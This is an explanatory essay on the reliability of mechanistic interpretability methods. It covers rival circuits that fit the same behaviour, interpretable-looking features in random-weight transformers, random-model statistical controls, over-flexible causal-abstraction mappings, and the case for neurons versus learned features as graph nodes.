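To predict where a model will fail, researchers need to know which mechanism it uses. They usually test a proposed circuit by checking that it reproduces the model's behaviour. But very different circuits can pass this test for the same behaviour, and some methods find readable structure even in networks that have learned nothing.

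### How two circuits can both pass

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To find the circuit, a researcher sets units to 0 and checks whether the output still equals X.

| Units kept | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
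|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (full network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three versions give the same output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because A alone and B alone are equally small. The last two columns identify the right circuit, because forcing either unit on turns on the full network's output, and only the circuit with both units predicts this in both cases.

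Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the Dallas question may be a real example, since its graph had direct links to Austin as well as the route through Texas. If each route could produce the answer alone, a circuit with only the direct links would also output "Austin", and a researcher who found only that circuit would conclude that Haiku had memorized the answer. Swapping Texas for California showed that the route through Texas matters too.

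### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how common such rivals are, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

They searched for explanations in both of the ways that researchers use on larger models:

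- **Circuit first.** They listed the possible sub-networks and kept those that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each of these circuits, they then looked for every way to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or NOR.
- **Algorithm first.** They started from an algorithm for XOR and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate values, including when they swapped those values between inputs.

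The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The algorithm-first search tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

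These totals overstate the number of serious rivals. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, but these use only six ways of dividing the neurons' activity into 0s and 1s. The four readings that share each division differ only in what a neuron would do with a combination of inputs that never occurs. For example, one neuron is on unless both inputs are 1, and another is on only if both are 0, so the second is never on while the first is off. Researchers could rule out many of these readings by forcing the neurons into the missing combinations, though six rivals for a single circuit would still be a problem.

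It is unclear how far the problem extends to large models. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, which is encouraging because LLMs learn many tasks. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, so this result is weak evidence about large models.

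### Rivals in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in an LLM, but there are good reasons to expect rival circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same behaviour. A model has an enormous number of possible circuits, since even 100 links have about $10^{30}$ subsets. Some subsets that share few links must therefore push the answer in nearly the same direction. If the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, the small remaining difference doesn't change that answer. The proof shows that rivals exist, but not that the usual search methods often return them.

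In practice, the methods do return different circuits for the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the statistics of the inputs while keeping the task fixed yielded circuits that looked different but were interchangeable. The paper calls this "phantom specialization" because each circuit looks specialized for one type of input but isn't.

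The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable, and their differences came from defensible choices in the analysis. Both findings may be right, since the other study varied the inputs and this one varied the analysis. This finding is more worrying for claims about schemas, because two research groups could study the same model and task and find circuits that do different things.

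*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a more direct test on three families of pretrained models. The researchers tested every subset of the neurons that an ordinary analysis would report for a question. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The researchers also compared two standard ways of switching off a neuron, setting its activity to zero and replacing it with activity from another input. The two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons.

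### Whether there has to be one right answer

Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control a model. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations are based on different underlying entities but give the same predictions.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe mechanisms at many levels, from molecules to organs, and no single level is the correct one. By the same reasoning, a template with slots and a diagram of individual neurons could both describe one computation well.

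This is a reasonable answer when the descriptions are at different levels and agree with each other. It doesn't help us choose between "Haiku has a general procedure for finding capitals" and "Haiku has memorized each state and its capital". Those are rival accounts of the same step, and they predict different behavior for a country invented in the prompt. More varied tests can separate them. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, adding new types of intervention can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. When several still fit, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one.

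### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether sparse autoencoders find readable features in untrained models. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers. In some versions they kept the original token embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token), and in others they randomized those too. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the trained and random models.

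Researchers usually score a feature with a second language model, which reads texts that activate the feature, writes a description, and then uses the description to judge whether marked words activate it. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest models. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations were often similar for trained and random weights.

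The random models do have readable features, but they are simple ones. In one random version of the largest model, a feature at layer 12 responded to the word "small", and one at layer 24 responded to "tasks". A random network gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector, and random layers need not destroy the pattern. Suppose an activation vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the few active features and $D$ contains their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

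$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same features are active and only their directions have changed. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that a nonlinear layer with random weights can preserve this structure too, and may even make it sparser. When they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the description scores fell to about chance.

One of their measures did separate trained from random models. For each feature, they calculated how its activity was spread over different tokens:

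$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$, in the texts that activate it most. $H$ is 0 if the feature responds only to "small" and rises as the feature responds to more tokens. $H$ generally increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. A high $H$ alone isn't enough, because features that respond to unrelated tokens also score highly. Only the trained models had features that were spread over many tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

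This matters for attribution graphs because their nodes are learned features, and a readable label on a node doesn't show that the model learned to compute anything there. The better evidence in the Haiku studies comes from interventions, and from features that worked across languages or in both sums and citations, which a feature that merely detects one word could not do.

### A dead salmon and a p-value

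In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard methods of the time, they found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a routine check for similar errors in AI research. Researchers run their whole analysis on the real model and again on $B$ versions with random weights. They score each result in the same way and calculate

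$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random models that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random models match the real one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random models are enough to bring $p$ below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches the real model.

The check changed the conclusions of three probing experiments:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, beat guessing at whether a film review was positive. But no layer was distinguishable from 100 random versions of BERT. A probe can do fairly well by learning which words are common in bad reviews, and random layers preserve that information.
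- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers did better than the random versions.
- **Places.** In Pythia-160M, a probe could partly recover the latitude and longitude of places from the token embeddings alone, with an $R^2$ of about 0.45 (1 would be perfect). After passing through random layers, this fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was far beyond chance.

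Pythia's layers do learn something about geography, but a comparison with guessing would have overstated how much, because it would have included information that was already in the embeddings. The clusters for 15 notations in the study of logic circuits had the same problem, since they were present before the first layer ran.

A network with random weights is an easy control to beat, and for some claims it is the wrong comparison. A random transformer would probably not turn a list of words into a grid, because it has no attention heads that reliably copy the previous word. A trained model's grid would therefore pass the test even if it were only a side effect of neighbour mixing, which trained copying heads produce. A good control keeps the rival mechanism and removes the proposed one. The paper also suggests milder controls, such as randomizing one block, shuffling labels, or using a partly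 trained version of the model.

One objection is that these failures call for better methods, not more statistics. The paper argues in response that many of the better methods, such as probes with limited capacity, are already statistical remedies, even if they aren't described that way. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. An attribution graph is arguably exploratory until someone tests it with interventions.

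### When the mapping does the work

Researchers who start from an algorithm often rely on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Roughly, the algorithm correctly describes a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for the field and a protection against "just-so" stories.

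The difficulty lies in the word "corresponding". A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train a mapping $\phi$ that rearranges the activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. To change the variable, they swap those coordinates with ones from another input and then map back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h),\ \phi(h_{\text{other}}))\big)$$

Here $h$ and $h_{\text{other}}$ are the activations on the two inputs. The score is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

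Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, then almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof's two most important assumptions are that, at every layer, different inputs produce different activations and every possible answer can be reached from some activation.

This is enough because a sufficiently flexible $\phi$ can act as a codebook with an entry for every possible restaurant story. Each story produces a different activation, so the codebook can identify the story and look up what John ordered. After a swap from lasagna to soup, the codebook supplies an activation that makes the network answer "soup". Every swap therefore succeeds, even if the network itself never worked out what John ordered.

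Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, 100% of swaps succeeded on Pythia models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the flexible mapping fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training.

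A high score is somewhat more informative when the mapping is restricted. A linear $\phi$, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, scored close to perfect only when the model was fully trained, and its score roughly followed the model's own progress. Linear mappings are reasonable if models store information as directions, but there is evidence that some concepts aren't stored that way. Even the linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may have learned part of the answer.

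A second safeguard is to test on new content. The flexible mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names but scored low when all the names were new, much as a codebook fails on names it has no entries for. A schema should pass a test on new content, and the same test is a good check on the mapping.

Most of the stronger evidence for slots in LLMs doesn't depend on a flexible mapping. The patches in the study of nonsense-word patterns copied activity directly, without a trained mapping. Anthropic's researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" using directions they had calculated from general text, rather than fitted to make the swaps succeed. McCoy and colleagues did fit an equation to GPT-OSS, but they limited the equation's form and tested it on combinations they had left out of the fitting.

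### Neurons or learned features

Every graph also depends on the choice of nodes. Learned features became the usual choice because individual neurons looked uninterpretable. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes two studies from 2023 as especially influential. In an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

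The leading explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, thinks this was mostly a mistake. For some of these neurons, researchers can see what the things have in common by following the neuron through training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job in each direction of strong activity, positive or negative. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as a single job.

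In November 2026, Goodfire published more systematic results on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that:

- removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers increased its prediction loss by only 2.9%
- most neurons have a single role, or one role that matters far more than the others
- from a written description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage
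- simulated activity based on the descriptions recovered 73% of the damage from switching off a neuron, out of the damage that could be recovered
- AI agents could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is a fairly easy test because a random passage is usually about something else. The 73% figure applies to strong activations. Given what Heap and colleagues found, it would help to know how neurons in a random network score on the same tests. Still, both figures are far above the 1.7% from 2023. The text written by agents is especially convincing evidence, because a vague description would be of little use in writing it.

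Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Using neurons as nodes would remove one source of doubt about attribution graphs, because neurons are parts of the model itself. The graphs would not need a replacement for the MLP layers, or error nodes to cover the replacement's mistakes. The number of steps in a graph would no longer depend on the type of transcoder, as it did for the prompt about Denmark. Graphs of different prompts would also draw their nodes from the same fixed set.

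With a fixed set of nodes, researchers would still have to group the nodes and explain why attention heads attend to the tokens they do. Different examples might also involve different nodes from that set, which is why Li and Subramani concluded that neurons are too fine-grained to describe a task as a whole.

There is still a good case for learned features. MLP neurons are only one part of a transformer, and information moving between positions or layers must pass through the residual stream, which has no such neurons. A model could also spread a slot over many numbers, as in the tensor-product example. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. But learned features depend on how researchers train them, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists features that split, or that change from one training run to the next, among the known failures of sparse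 autoencoders.

Interpreting each neuron would not be enough to tell whether a model has schemas. Every unit in the 1986 room network was interpretable, but the network's schemas were in the connections between units.

### Networks that are easier to check

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a transformer to have simple circuits by forcing most of its weights to be zero, so that each part connected to few others. They then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on general text.

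The researchers also ran the opposite test, removing only the circuit, a tiny fraction of the nodes. Performance on the task collapsed. In the A-or-B network, a circuit with only A would have failed this test, because B could still have performed the task. Showing that a circuit is both sufficient and necessary therefore rules out backup routes of this type.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models have a readable function by themselves, which is not true of ordinary models. But a clean circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that an ordinary LLM works the same way. OpenAI's researchers tried to connect the two with "bridges", linear maps trained to convert between the activations of a sparse model and an existing dense one. A bridge lets researchers check whether a change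 to the sparse model has the expected effect in the dense one.

Nobody knows the true circuit of a weight-sparse model in advance. To know it, researchers have to build the network themselves. McCoy and colleagues did this to check their equation, with one network that used real tensor products and one that did not. Researchers could test circuit tracing the same way, using a transformer compiled by hand to fill slots, like the one in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. They would trace that model and a second one that gives the same answers from a memorized table. If the two graphs looked alike, a similar graph from an LLM would not be evidence of slots.
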